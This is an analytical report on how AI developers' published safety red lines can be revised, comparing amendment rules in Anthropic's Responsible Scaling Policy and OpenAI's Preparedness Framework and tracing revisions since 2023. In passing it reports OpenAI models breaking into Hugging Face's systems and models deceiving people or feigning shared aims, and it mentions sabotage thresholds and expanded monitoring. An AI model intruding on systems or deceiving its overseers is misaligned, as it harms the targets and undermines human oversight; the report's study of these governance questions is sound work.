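# Making AI developers' red lines harder to revise: amendment rules and entrenchment

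## Red lines, and why they are easy to change

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will deal with the risk that a model causes a catastrophe or helps someone cause one. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies.

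*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes what these frameworks usually contain: which routes to disaster worry the company, how it tests its models for the relevant abilities, what safety measures it will apply once a model has those abilities, and how it will make sure it keeps to all this. Red lines belong with the safety measures. Alaga and colleagues use the term only for thresholds past which a developer must stop enlarging or releasing a system until it has made the system safe. Many published limits require less than a full stop, but the question of who may change them is the same, so this report uses "red line" for any published limit at which a developer says it will stop, delay or add safeguards. There is no general standard for how much risk is acceptable, and each developer draws its own lines.

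Most red lines are conditional promises. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through an example. Karnofsky helped develop the idea, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president. The example concerns a person with ill intent, a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no relevant expertise. A model crosses the line when its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than one in ten, of making and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. The company may then release the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who holds them can strip out the safeguards. A company that cannot meet both conditions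 must not release the model or even keep it.

Something close to this happened in 2026. Under the two main levels of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it also requires safeguards during the development of a "Critical" model. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have Critical abilities in cyberattack. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened security and kept many of Astra's training and testing jobs on hold until they met the new requirements. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI then released Astra with stronger protections,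 which it summarised in a safety overview.

The red line had some effect, but in the August announcement OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. Most of that document dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and models were now approaching or reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when it was written. OpenAI was about to rewrite the document containing a limit that its own model had just reached, and the framework's terms did not require any outsider to agree.

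### The default rule

A body that adopts a policy by ordinary decision can repeal it the same way. If a board resolves by simple majority in March not to release a certain kind of model, it can reverse that decision by simple majority in April, because it has no less authority than it had before. Clubs, committees and most parliaments work the same way.

When one person makes a promise to another, the person who received it can insist that it be kept. According to a set of notes on the political theorist Stephen Holmes, the trouble with binding oneself is that nobody can enforce it. A published red line looks like a promise to the public, and a company that abandons one may damage its reputation, but the public ordinarily has no vote on the change. Outsiders also have limited means of knowing whether a company is keeping to its current red lines. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio,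 Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that frameworks differ a good deal in enforceability and that no standardised outside audits of them exist.

To entrench a rule is to make it harder to change than an ordinary decision of the same body. National constitutions are the familiar example, and the objections to entrenching them are old. *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (Holmes, 1988) collects several, including the questions of why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over the living and why a minority should be able to block an amendment. The same questions apply to companies. The directors of 2026 know much more about AI than those of 2023 did, and it is not obvious that the earlier board should be able to bind the later one.

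### Where a red line can sit

How hard a red line is to change depends first on the kind of instrument that contains it. The table lists these instruments from easiest to hardest to change.

| Instrument | Who can change it | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Management practice | Executives | A decision, sometimes an announcement |
| Board-approved policy | The board | An ordinary vote, plus any steps the policy itself lays down |
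| Contract | The company and the other party together | The other party's consent, or the cost of a breach |
| Corporate charter | Usually the board and the shareholders | A formal vote of each |
| Statute | The legislature | New legislation, which a company can lobby for but cannot pass |

Much of what developers do about safety is on the lowest rung. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in a blog post that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. He had himself recommended 60 to 90 days, and he said that Anthropic might lengthen the period, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A chief executive who sets a rule by announcement can ordinarily tighten or loosen it the same way. OpenAI's newer practices are similarly easy to change. *Managing frontier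 AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches the public. These practices may well be stricter than anything in a formal framework, but they are also the easiest to drop.

Most red lines sit one level higher, in company policy. Documents at the upper levels are harder to change but tend to be vaguer. A charter typically states a purpose, such as benefit to humanity, and it would be unusual for one to specify a test score at which a model counts as dangerous. Higher levels also don't always protect a red line better. A contract with an investor who will sign any waiver protects less than a policy that a stubborn board takes seriously, and a charter does little to prevent changes when one person holds most of the votes.

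A law can require a company to have red lines without fixing where they are. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Only the legislature can remove that duty, but each developer still sets its own thresholds as company policy.

A company can also split its commitments between documents with different legal force. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explaining how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, while the Preparedness Framework continued to cover internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has two documents, and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin considers the one for legal compliance weaker than the RSP, with no binding provisions on the company's internal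 use of its models. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the complaint in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

### The parts of an amendment rule

Within any one instrument, the difficulty of change depends on the amendment rule, which sets who may change a framework, whose agreement they need, what evidence is required and how fast the change can happen. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for updates, though a few contain little more than a statement that updates will come.

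Suppose a company wants to raise the score at which it treats a model as dangerous. If only the chief executive can propose changes, the safety staff cannot offer a stricter version, and every proposal comes from someone with a product to launch.

An amendment rule also sets who must agree to a change. If a trust or an expert panel has a right of consent, the change fails without its agreement. If it has only a right of consultation, the company must hear its view, but the board can go ahead over its objections. Where the deciding body votes, the rule may require a supermajority, a threshold above one half such as two thirds.

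The rule may also require evidence. Magic, a company that builds AI for writing software, allowed its thresholds to be raised if public evidence emerged that more capable models could spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. It also required board approval, with input from outside advisers. Many rules require no particular evidence, so a developer can revise a red line because it has changed its mind.

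The easiest part to overlook is time. A company can time a same-day change to suit a launch, but if the change must wait three months, it has to plan ahead. The last part is publication. A company can post the new text and remove the old, or it can list every difference and give its reasons. Anthropic keeps a public archive of the safety goals that accompany the RSP, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), which preserves old goals in their original wording. One goal, on building an internal system to attack the company's own safeguards, is listed with the date Anthropic set it, its January 2027 deadline, and the October 2026 date on which Anthropic counted it as done. Readers can therefore compare the promise with the result, which they couldn't do if the old page had been removed.

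### Learning and pressure

Whether any of these parts should be strict depends on why companies revise their red lines. They may have learned something, or keeping them may have become burdensome, and often both are partly true.

The case for easy revision is that developers keep learning about the risks and how to manage them. Karnofsky warns that many of today's tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived in another year or two, and that the risks getting attention now may not turn out to be the important ones. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 supports his point. Before the Hugging Face break-in, it concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Afterwards it widened the monitoring considerably, which it estimates takes a fifth as much computing power as the monitored activity itself.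 That was a tightening, a change that makes a commitment stronger, and a rule that delayed it would have done harm. Learning can also justify a loosening, a change that makes a commitment weaker, when a feared ability proves harmless.

Karnofsky also doubts that promises companies make voluntarily will hold them back for long when there is a great deal of money to be made.

A company may want to drop a red line because it has learned that the risk is lower or because holding the line has become more expensive, and a simple calculation shows the difference. Let *p* be the chance that releasing a model without some safeguard leads to disaster, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the cost of waiting until the safeguard is ready. Waiting is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose *p* is one in a thousand, *L* is $100 billion, and waiting costs $50 million. The expected loss is $100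 million, so the company should wait. If new tests show that *p* is really one in ten thousand, the expected loss drops to $10 million, and the company has learned something that gives it a good reason to release. If *p* instead stays the same while investors grow impatient and the cost of waiting climbs to $300 million, the company again finds it worthwhile to release, but the model is exactly as dangerous as before.

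The second story is worse than the arithmetic suggests, because the company bears the cost of waiting, while other people would bear most of the loss. A company that counts only its own share of *L* will give way much sooner than it should.

Rivals make the distinction harder to apply. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model, a company loses more by waiting, which is pressure. But waiting may also prevent less harm than before, since the dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, and a sensible policy would take that change in the facts into account. Karnofsky accepts this argument and suggests that early commitments include an escape clause for cases where someone outside the system is close to building a more capable model. Such a clause may be reasonable, but it also gives a company under pressure a respectable reason to abandon its commitment, and the company itself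 will usually judge how close the rival is.

The two kinds of revision can look identical from outside, because either can appear as a new version with a higher threshold and a paragraph about improved understanding. Judgement can also drift without any formal revision. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a red line from 2020 under which developers would pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done this or come near it, and the post concludes that companies should behave as though they had made the promise. These behaviours may have turned out to be less alarming than a writer in 2020 would have guessed, but people would also say that if they had merely got used to them.

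### Ulysses and his crew

The usual argument for a company making its own rules harder to change comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He knows the song will make him want to steer toward them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast beforehand and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, examines the traditional account of such precommitment, in which people decide in a cold moment to prevent a hot decision later. For an AI developer, a finished model, a rival's launch and a falling share price would be enough to create a hot moment, even without much passion.

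Spinoza, whom the philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), applied the story to government. The crew obeyed Ulysses by refusing his later orders, and a king's ministers likewise obey him when they refuse a command that breaks his own fundamental laws. The rope would have been useless without the crew. Someone who doesn't share the temptation must be able to refuse, and no one has that power over a company policy that executives or directors can rewrite at will. This is the main reason several of the devices for entrenching red lines involve an outsider.

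AI developers don't know exactly where the dangers lie, so a company that binds itself firmly to a badly drawn red line may have prepared for the wrong danger.

A further difficulty is that the people who write a constitution may be trying to bind others rather than themselves. Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) treated constitutions as a society's way of binding itself, but in his later book he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with a correction: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than his old view, and points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. He adds that treating a group as one large individual can be very misleading.

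A company is also a group, so a board that entrenches a red line constrains future executives, directors and shareholders. Safety staff who press for a strict rule may mainly want to restrain their colleagues on the product teams, and a developer that lobbies for a statute constrains its competitors as well as itself. These effects don't make the rule a bad one, since the people it binds may be those who would otherwise break it. But a company's claim to have bound itself needs checking against the amendment rule, because the people who wrote the red line may have kept the power to lift it, for instance by holding enough votes to amend the charter on their own.

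## What developers' own rules say about changing their red lines

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in three sentences how it can be amended. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its board. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, record the differences in a changelog, and keep the current version on its website.

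These terms come from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. It seems to have still been the latest version in mid-November, when Zinner found nothing on Anthropic's policy page dated later than its August risk report (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Another revision may be coming, as IBTimes UK reports in *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* that the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale discussed possible policy updates meant to keep humans in control of frontier model development.

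### How much Anthropic's clause slows a change

It isn't clear whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to propose changes together. If they do, the officer could block a loosening by refusing to propose it. But Anthropic also lists proposing updates among the officer's own duties, which suggests that either of them can act alone. The officer is an employee, and the policy's governance rules don't cover who appoints or removes them, so any veto they have depends on their position in the company. Nobody else has a stated right to propose changes, so a director who wanted a stricter red line would have to persuade one of the two, although a board can usually get its chief executive to propose something.

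Anthropic's amendment clause sets no voting threshold, so an ordinary board decision is presumably enough. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) but doesn't need its consent. Anthropic doesn't specify how long the trustees get to consider a change or whether their views will be made public, so the board could adopt a change the day after hearing their objections. Directors have some reason to listen because the trustees can elect most of them, but that power works slowly and a policy change can be quick.

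The clause also requires no waiting period, so Anthropic could publish a looser threshold and release a model under it the same day without breaking its own rule. It would not need any particular kind of evidence, and loosening a threshold takes the same steps as tightening one. The policy has no expiry date. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This might catch a board that skipped the consultation, but the review covers only procedure, so a reviewer would have no reason to comment on a bad amendment that the board had adopted correctly.

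Anthropic defended this arrangement when the newsletter Obsolete asked what a commitment means if the company can walk it back without public scrutiny. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson rejected the idea that the policy "can be updated at any time" and pointed to the process defined in the amendment clause. That process does stop the chief executive from changing the policy alone, but it has no minimum length, so in practice Anthropic can update the policy whenever the board is willing.

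The published record of changes is better than the notice. Anthropic's changelog for version 3.4 lists five numbered changes and gives reasons for most of them. The company also explains recent policy changes in its regular risk reports, as in a section of its August *Risk Report* (2026). For several versions, it has published a marked-up comparison showing every textual change, which lets readers check its summary against the text. In summer 2026, the version list on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) included comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026. The changelog entry for 3.0 is two sentences long, one of which links to an explanation elsewhere. A marked-up comparison of two almost entirely different documents may not have been very readable, but a complete rewrite is also where readers can most easily miss that a commitment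 has been removed.

### What the trust can veto

The LTBT has firmer powers elsewhere in the same policy. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which describes the dangers its models pose and why it thinks the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report and then share it with the board and the LTBT. But the board and the LTBT must both approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on what it calls marginal risk analysis, an argument that its own models add relatively little danger given the risks other developers' models unavoidably pose.

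The LTBT can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers. Anthropic added both powers in version 3.2, in April 2026.

The trustees can block some decisions Anthropic makes under the policy, but they cannot block a change to the policy itself. Suppose the trustees refuse to approve a Risk Report that depends on marginal risk analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose deleting the approval requirement. The board would have to consult the trustees, but could then adopt the change anyway and publish it the same day. The two executives could then approve the report themselves without anyone having broken the rules.

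If Anthropic deleted the veto, the change would appear in the public changelog, and the trustees could use their votes to replace directors. These consequences make it hard to imagine the company doing so over a minor disagreement. But a veto is supposed to matter in major disagreements, and the people this one restrains can remove it.

Anthropic's own staff would probably also decide when the veto applies. The policy requires the LTBT's approval if marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, but Anthropic doesn't name anyone to judge whether it does. The Responsible Scaling Officer is generally responsible for interpreting the policy. An executive who wanted to avoid the trustees could present this comparison with rivals as secondary.

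### Changes that need no amendment

Anthropic keeps many of its concrete targets outside the policy, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which has dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making sure that models don't cause harm on their own) and public policy. The amendment clause doesn't cover these goals. In the policy, Anthropic calls them public goals, not hard commitments, and names nobody who must approve changes to them. It shares the Roadmap with all full-time employees, the board and the LTBT, and its Risk Reports must discuss changes to the goals and any failures to meet them.

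Anthropic's one restriction on weakening a goal is that it will "strive to avoid" making the goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. This rule is mild and covers only one possible reason for doing so. It doesn't apply, for example, if Anthropic could meet a goal but would rather spend the money elsewhere.

Something like that happened in 2026 with a goal concerning a small prototype of how Anthropic's work would look under extreme security, including networks isolated from the outside. The first phase was due on 15 May, but on 5 May Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September because it had decided to put the resources into a broader set of security improvements that it thought would do more good. On 19 October the company reported in the log on its Roadmap page (Anthropic, 2026) that it had broadly achieved the goal, but had not focused on the physical security controls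 that were supposed to accompany the prototype. Its reasons for the delay may well have been good, but nobody outside the company had to agree with them, and no stated rule required the board to agree either.

The goal on alignment is harder to judge. Anthropic had planned to check a representative sample of its training data against its published constitution, which describes how its models should behave. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews were missing, and stopped running it routinely, which looks like learning from the result. But Anthropic also reported that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended, and it retired the whole goal on 19 October, 18 days after the target date, while it considered a replacement.

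Small changes of wording matter too. The same alignment goal originally committed Anthropic to updating the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July, Anthropic changed the start of this period to the day it deploys a model trained on the new text, inside or outside the company. Anthropic described this in the log as a clarification. But it has to train a model before deploying it, so the 90 days will usually start later than before, and the public may wait longer to see the new constitution. Readers can find the change in Anthropic's archive.

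Risk Reports work in a similar way. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a report, it promises either to keep to that description or to report noteworthy departures from it, usually in the next report. Readers may therefore learn of a change some months after it happened. Anthropic also promises to try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. It is stricter about its ASL-3 protections, which guard against the theft of models and their use in making chemical or biological weapons. It says the details may change but the protections will stay at least as robust over time. This is close to a one-way rule, but the commitment is itself part of the policy, so the board could loosen it through the ordinary amendment clause.

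### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI also leaves the final decisions about safeguards to its own people. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, reviews evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards. The group can recommend that OpenAI release the model, test it further or strengthen its protections. OpenAI Leadership then decides, according to the company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

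This gives OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group a right to be consulted on individual models. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on a Risk Report. On paper, that officer therefore has more power over a decision than OpenAI's advisory group, though one person may be easier to replace or persuade than a committee.

OpenAI describes the framework as a living document that it expects to keep updating as it learns more. The announcement doesn't include a procedure for those updates. It also gives the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversees safety, no role in approving models or changing the framework. OpenAI may still have such rules, since companies don't usually put all their internal procedures in an announcement. But the public couldn't tell from the announcement alone whose agreement OpenAI needed for the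 revision it promised in August 2026.

### What happens when a rival is less careful

The announcement does set out one kind of loosening in detail. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. This is a competitor clause, a term that lets a developer relax a commitment because of what its rivals do. OpenAI attaches four conditions to it:

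- It must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

OpenAI doesn't say what the safeguards must be more protective than, but it presumably means the rival's. If so, the clause sets a minimum, and the least careful developer determines how low it is.

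Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a rival releases a dangerous system with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. Another company at 8 with the same clause could do the same. Neither would have broken its rules, but the industry would have moved most of the way towards its least protective member.

The condition about overall risk might prevent this. If the rival's model is less capable than OpenAI's, weakening OpenAI's safeguards would give attackers new capabilities and increase the risk. If the rival's model is just as capable, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that loosening its own safeguards would add little risk. But every other developer could reach the same conclusion, and five poorly protected models are probably more dangerous than one, if only because attackers could exploit a flaw in any of them.

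OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met these conditions. The public acknowledgement would let outsiders dispute that judgement, but the announcement does not require a delay between acknowledging an adjustment and making it.

OpenAI starts with a requirement that it may relax because of a rival, whereas Anthropic makes no unilateral promise to meet the safety standards it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others with weak protections went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In Appendix A of its policy, it accepts additional duties in circumstances where rivals make them easier to bear.

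If Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic also commits to match or exceed the overall protection of competitors that have a highly capable model or are about to have one, and to delay until it can. This commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every such competitor can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

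A weaker duty applies if a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describes this as a commitment to match the competitor. That slightly overstates the duty, because Anthropic promises a significant effort to match the safeguard and adds that it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

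None of these duties requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is probably when delaying would put it at the greatest disadvantage. This follows from Anthropic's reasoning. The safeguards it plans for itself would still apply, and the LTBT's veto would become relevant because a decision to go ahead would probably depend on marginal risk analysis. Anthropic would also have to publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. The trustees' approval would then be the main check on Anthropic from outside its management and board.

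The two clauses also treat uncertainty differently. OpenAI has to confirm that the risk landscape has changed before it loosens any requirements, so they stay in place if it can't tell. Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, which means it has no such duty when it is unsure. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these circumstances applies and will have to use its best judgement. It also says it may pause in other cases, and would strongly consider doing so.

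### A threshold that may already have been crossed

Appendix A may already matter. It calls a model "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's models meet this threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

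According to Zinner, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold.

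Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But together they make Appendix A hard to apply. The duty to delay depends on whether Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a particular kind of model, whereas a doubling in the rate of progress happens across a series of models. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means or when it expects them. Even if one is imminent, the duty to delay because of Anthropic's lead would also require clear evidence that no rival is close. The company was still evaluating what the determination implied.

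Anthropic can also revise the threshold's definition, as it did in April 2026 and again in July. In July it said that it would not consider the threshold crossed if progress were constant or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement. Appendix A depends on this definition, so the revision also changed when Anthropic's duties there begin, even though the appendix's text stayed the same.

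A precise definition would not have settled the matter either, because the estimates were so close to the threshold. In such cases, whoever interprets the red line has about as much power as whoever can amend it. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which reviewed an unredacted version, calculated that the report's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

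### The rules side by side

The table compares Anthropic's policy and Roadmap with OpenAI's April 2025 announcement of its framework. "Not covered" means the announcement has no rule on the point.

| | Anthropic, policy (version 3.4) | Anthropic, Roadmap | OpenAI, 2025 announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None named | Not covered |
| Approver | Board | None named | Not covered |
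| Notice before effect | None required; publication by the effective date | None required | Not covered |
| Outside consent | None; the LTBT is consulted | None; the LTBT receives the Roadmap | Not covered |
| Voting threshold | None set | None set | Not covered |
| Different treatment of loosening | None in the amendment clause | Anthropic will "strive to avoid" weakening goals it can't meet | Four conditions, when a rival's release is the reason |
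| Review or expiry date | No expiry; yearly outside review of compliance | Each goal has a target date | Not covered |
| Published record | Changelog; marked-up comparisons for some versions | Dated log and archive of old goals | Public acknowledgement of an adjustment made because of a rival |
| Competitor clause | Extra duties if Anthropic leads or its rivals are careful | None | Permission to loosen if a rival is careless |

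Anthropic's amendment clause includes board approval, consultation with a trust, and a published record. It has no waiting period, no requirement for a supermajority, outside consent or evidence, no stricter process for loosening red lines than for tightening them, and no expiry date. OpenAI's announcement includes confirmation that risks have changed and a public acknowledgement, but only for adjustments made because of a rival.

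Some of the missing safeguards have precedents. Magic's framework required evidence and outside advice. Anthropic already requires the LTBT's consent for some Risk Reports and for its choice of outside reviewers. It could extend that requirement to the whole policy just by replacing "in consultation with the LTBT" with "and the LTBT".

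## How developers have changed their red lines since 2023

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since publishing version 1.0 in September 2023. OpenAI has rewritten its Preparedness Framework once and promised to rewrite it again. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver have also published new versions of their frameworks. Anyone designing a stricter amendment rule would want to know which of these revisions it would have affected.

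### Anthropic's first two years

In version 1.0, Anthropic tied its promises to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards that a more capable model would need. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify. Its testing rules were more exact, requiring Anthropic to test its models every three months, use 1% of compute to draw out their abilities, and keep a sixfold buffer between its current models and a dangerous threshold.

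Version 2.0 followed on 15 October 2024. Anthropic extended the testing interval to six months, replaced the other two figures with general requirements, and decided against having its board approve tests in advance. On the same day, Anthropic reported some lapses under the old version. It had finished its latest tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed them to establish the sixfold buffer.

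Anthropic loosened two rules shortly after missing them. It explained that the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test often rather than well, and that nobody could yet predict precisely how large the buffer should be. A company might well learn these things only by trying to follow the rules, and a three-day delay hardly suggests strong commercial pressure. But a company that just found the rules inconvenient could have given the same reasons.

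Version 1.0 also had a red line for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Crossing it would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this line into a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and faster preparation instead, because it no longer believed that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3 safeguards.

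Other changes in version 2.0 tightened the policy. Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, gave the Responsible Scaling Officer more duties, and began asking outside experts for their views on its assessments.

Anthropic also broadened its competitor clause. Under version 1.0, it could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Under version 2.0, as GovAI explains, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's changelog lists eleven notable changes in version 2.0, but not this one. Judging by the changelog alone, this was a silent change, meaning a material change to a commitment that the developer does not identify in its own account of the revision.

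In version 2.1 of its policy, released in March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the AI research threshold in two. It also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said keeping the promise would add unnecessary complexity, and committed instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

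Anthropic made a much smaller revision, version 2.2, on 14 May 2025. Its ASL-3 security standard sets out which attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing a model. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most capable employees working for or under pressure from a foreign government. The revision amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

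Anthropic argued that the weapons threat ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that they would more likely gain that access through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model. This may be right, but the changelog did not explain whether Anthropic's security would have met the old standard, or why it had reached this view so close to the launch. Anthropic published a changelog entry and a marked-up comparison, so a duty to publish changes would have made no difference. A waiting period of even two weeks would have forced it to launch under the old standard or launch later.

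### The rewrite of February 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic summarised its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). This implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the whole document. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes about the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

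The table shows the main differences, drawing on the text of version 3.0 and on GovAI's comparison.

| Subject | Before (version 2.2) | After (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | None; duties to delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Security against theft by states | A requirement at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the industry |
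| Future safety levels | Safeguards for two levels beyond current abilities | Safeguards for the next level only |
| AI research threshold | Two levels, the lower being a model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | One level, a model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Duty at the AI research threshold | An "affirmative case" that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap |
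| Risk categories | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research | Chemical and biological weapons; AI research; sabotage by AI systems |
| Reporting | Reports on abilities and on safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, also covering some internal models |

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections already in place, so the loosening concerned what it would do with more capable future models. The older promise was weaker than it looked, because the competitor clause made all of it conditional. GovAI reports some disagreement about how firm the promise to pause had ever been. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, described the move away from an implied promise to pause as the version's biggest change.

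The rewrite also added some obligations, including to produce a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. Anthropic had to get an outside review if a report covered highly capable models and left out important information.

Besides the policy's argument that pausing alone would let careless rivals set the pace, Anthropic described problems with the red lines themselves in an announcement the same day. It had expected a crossed threshold to be a clear event that would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its models had approached thresholds without clearly passing them. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more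 powerful models are available by the time they end.

Anthropic had already run into the same difficulty with the AI research threshold. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for future models beyond a certain ability. Two weeks later it removed the threshold.

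Anthropic also cited slow government action and a shift in emphasis in the United States towards competitiveness and growth. It added that some of the safeguards the old policy pointed to might be impossible for a single company. A report by the research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would go against the intent of the policy. It preferred to change the policy openly before its models reached those levels.

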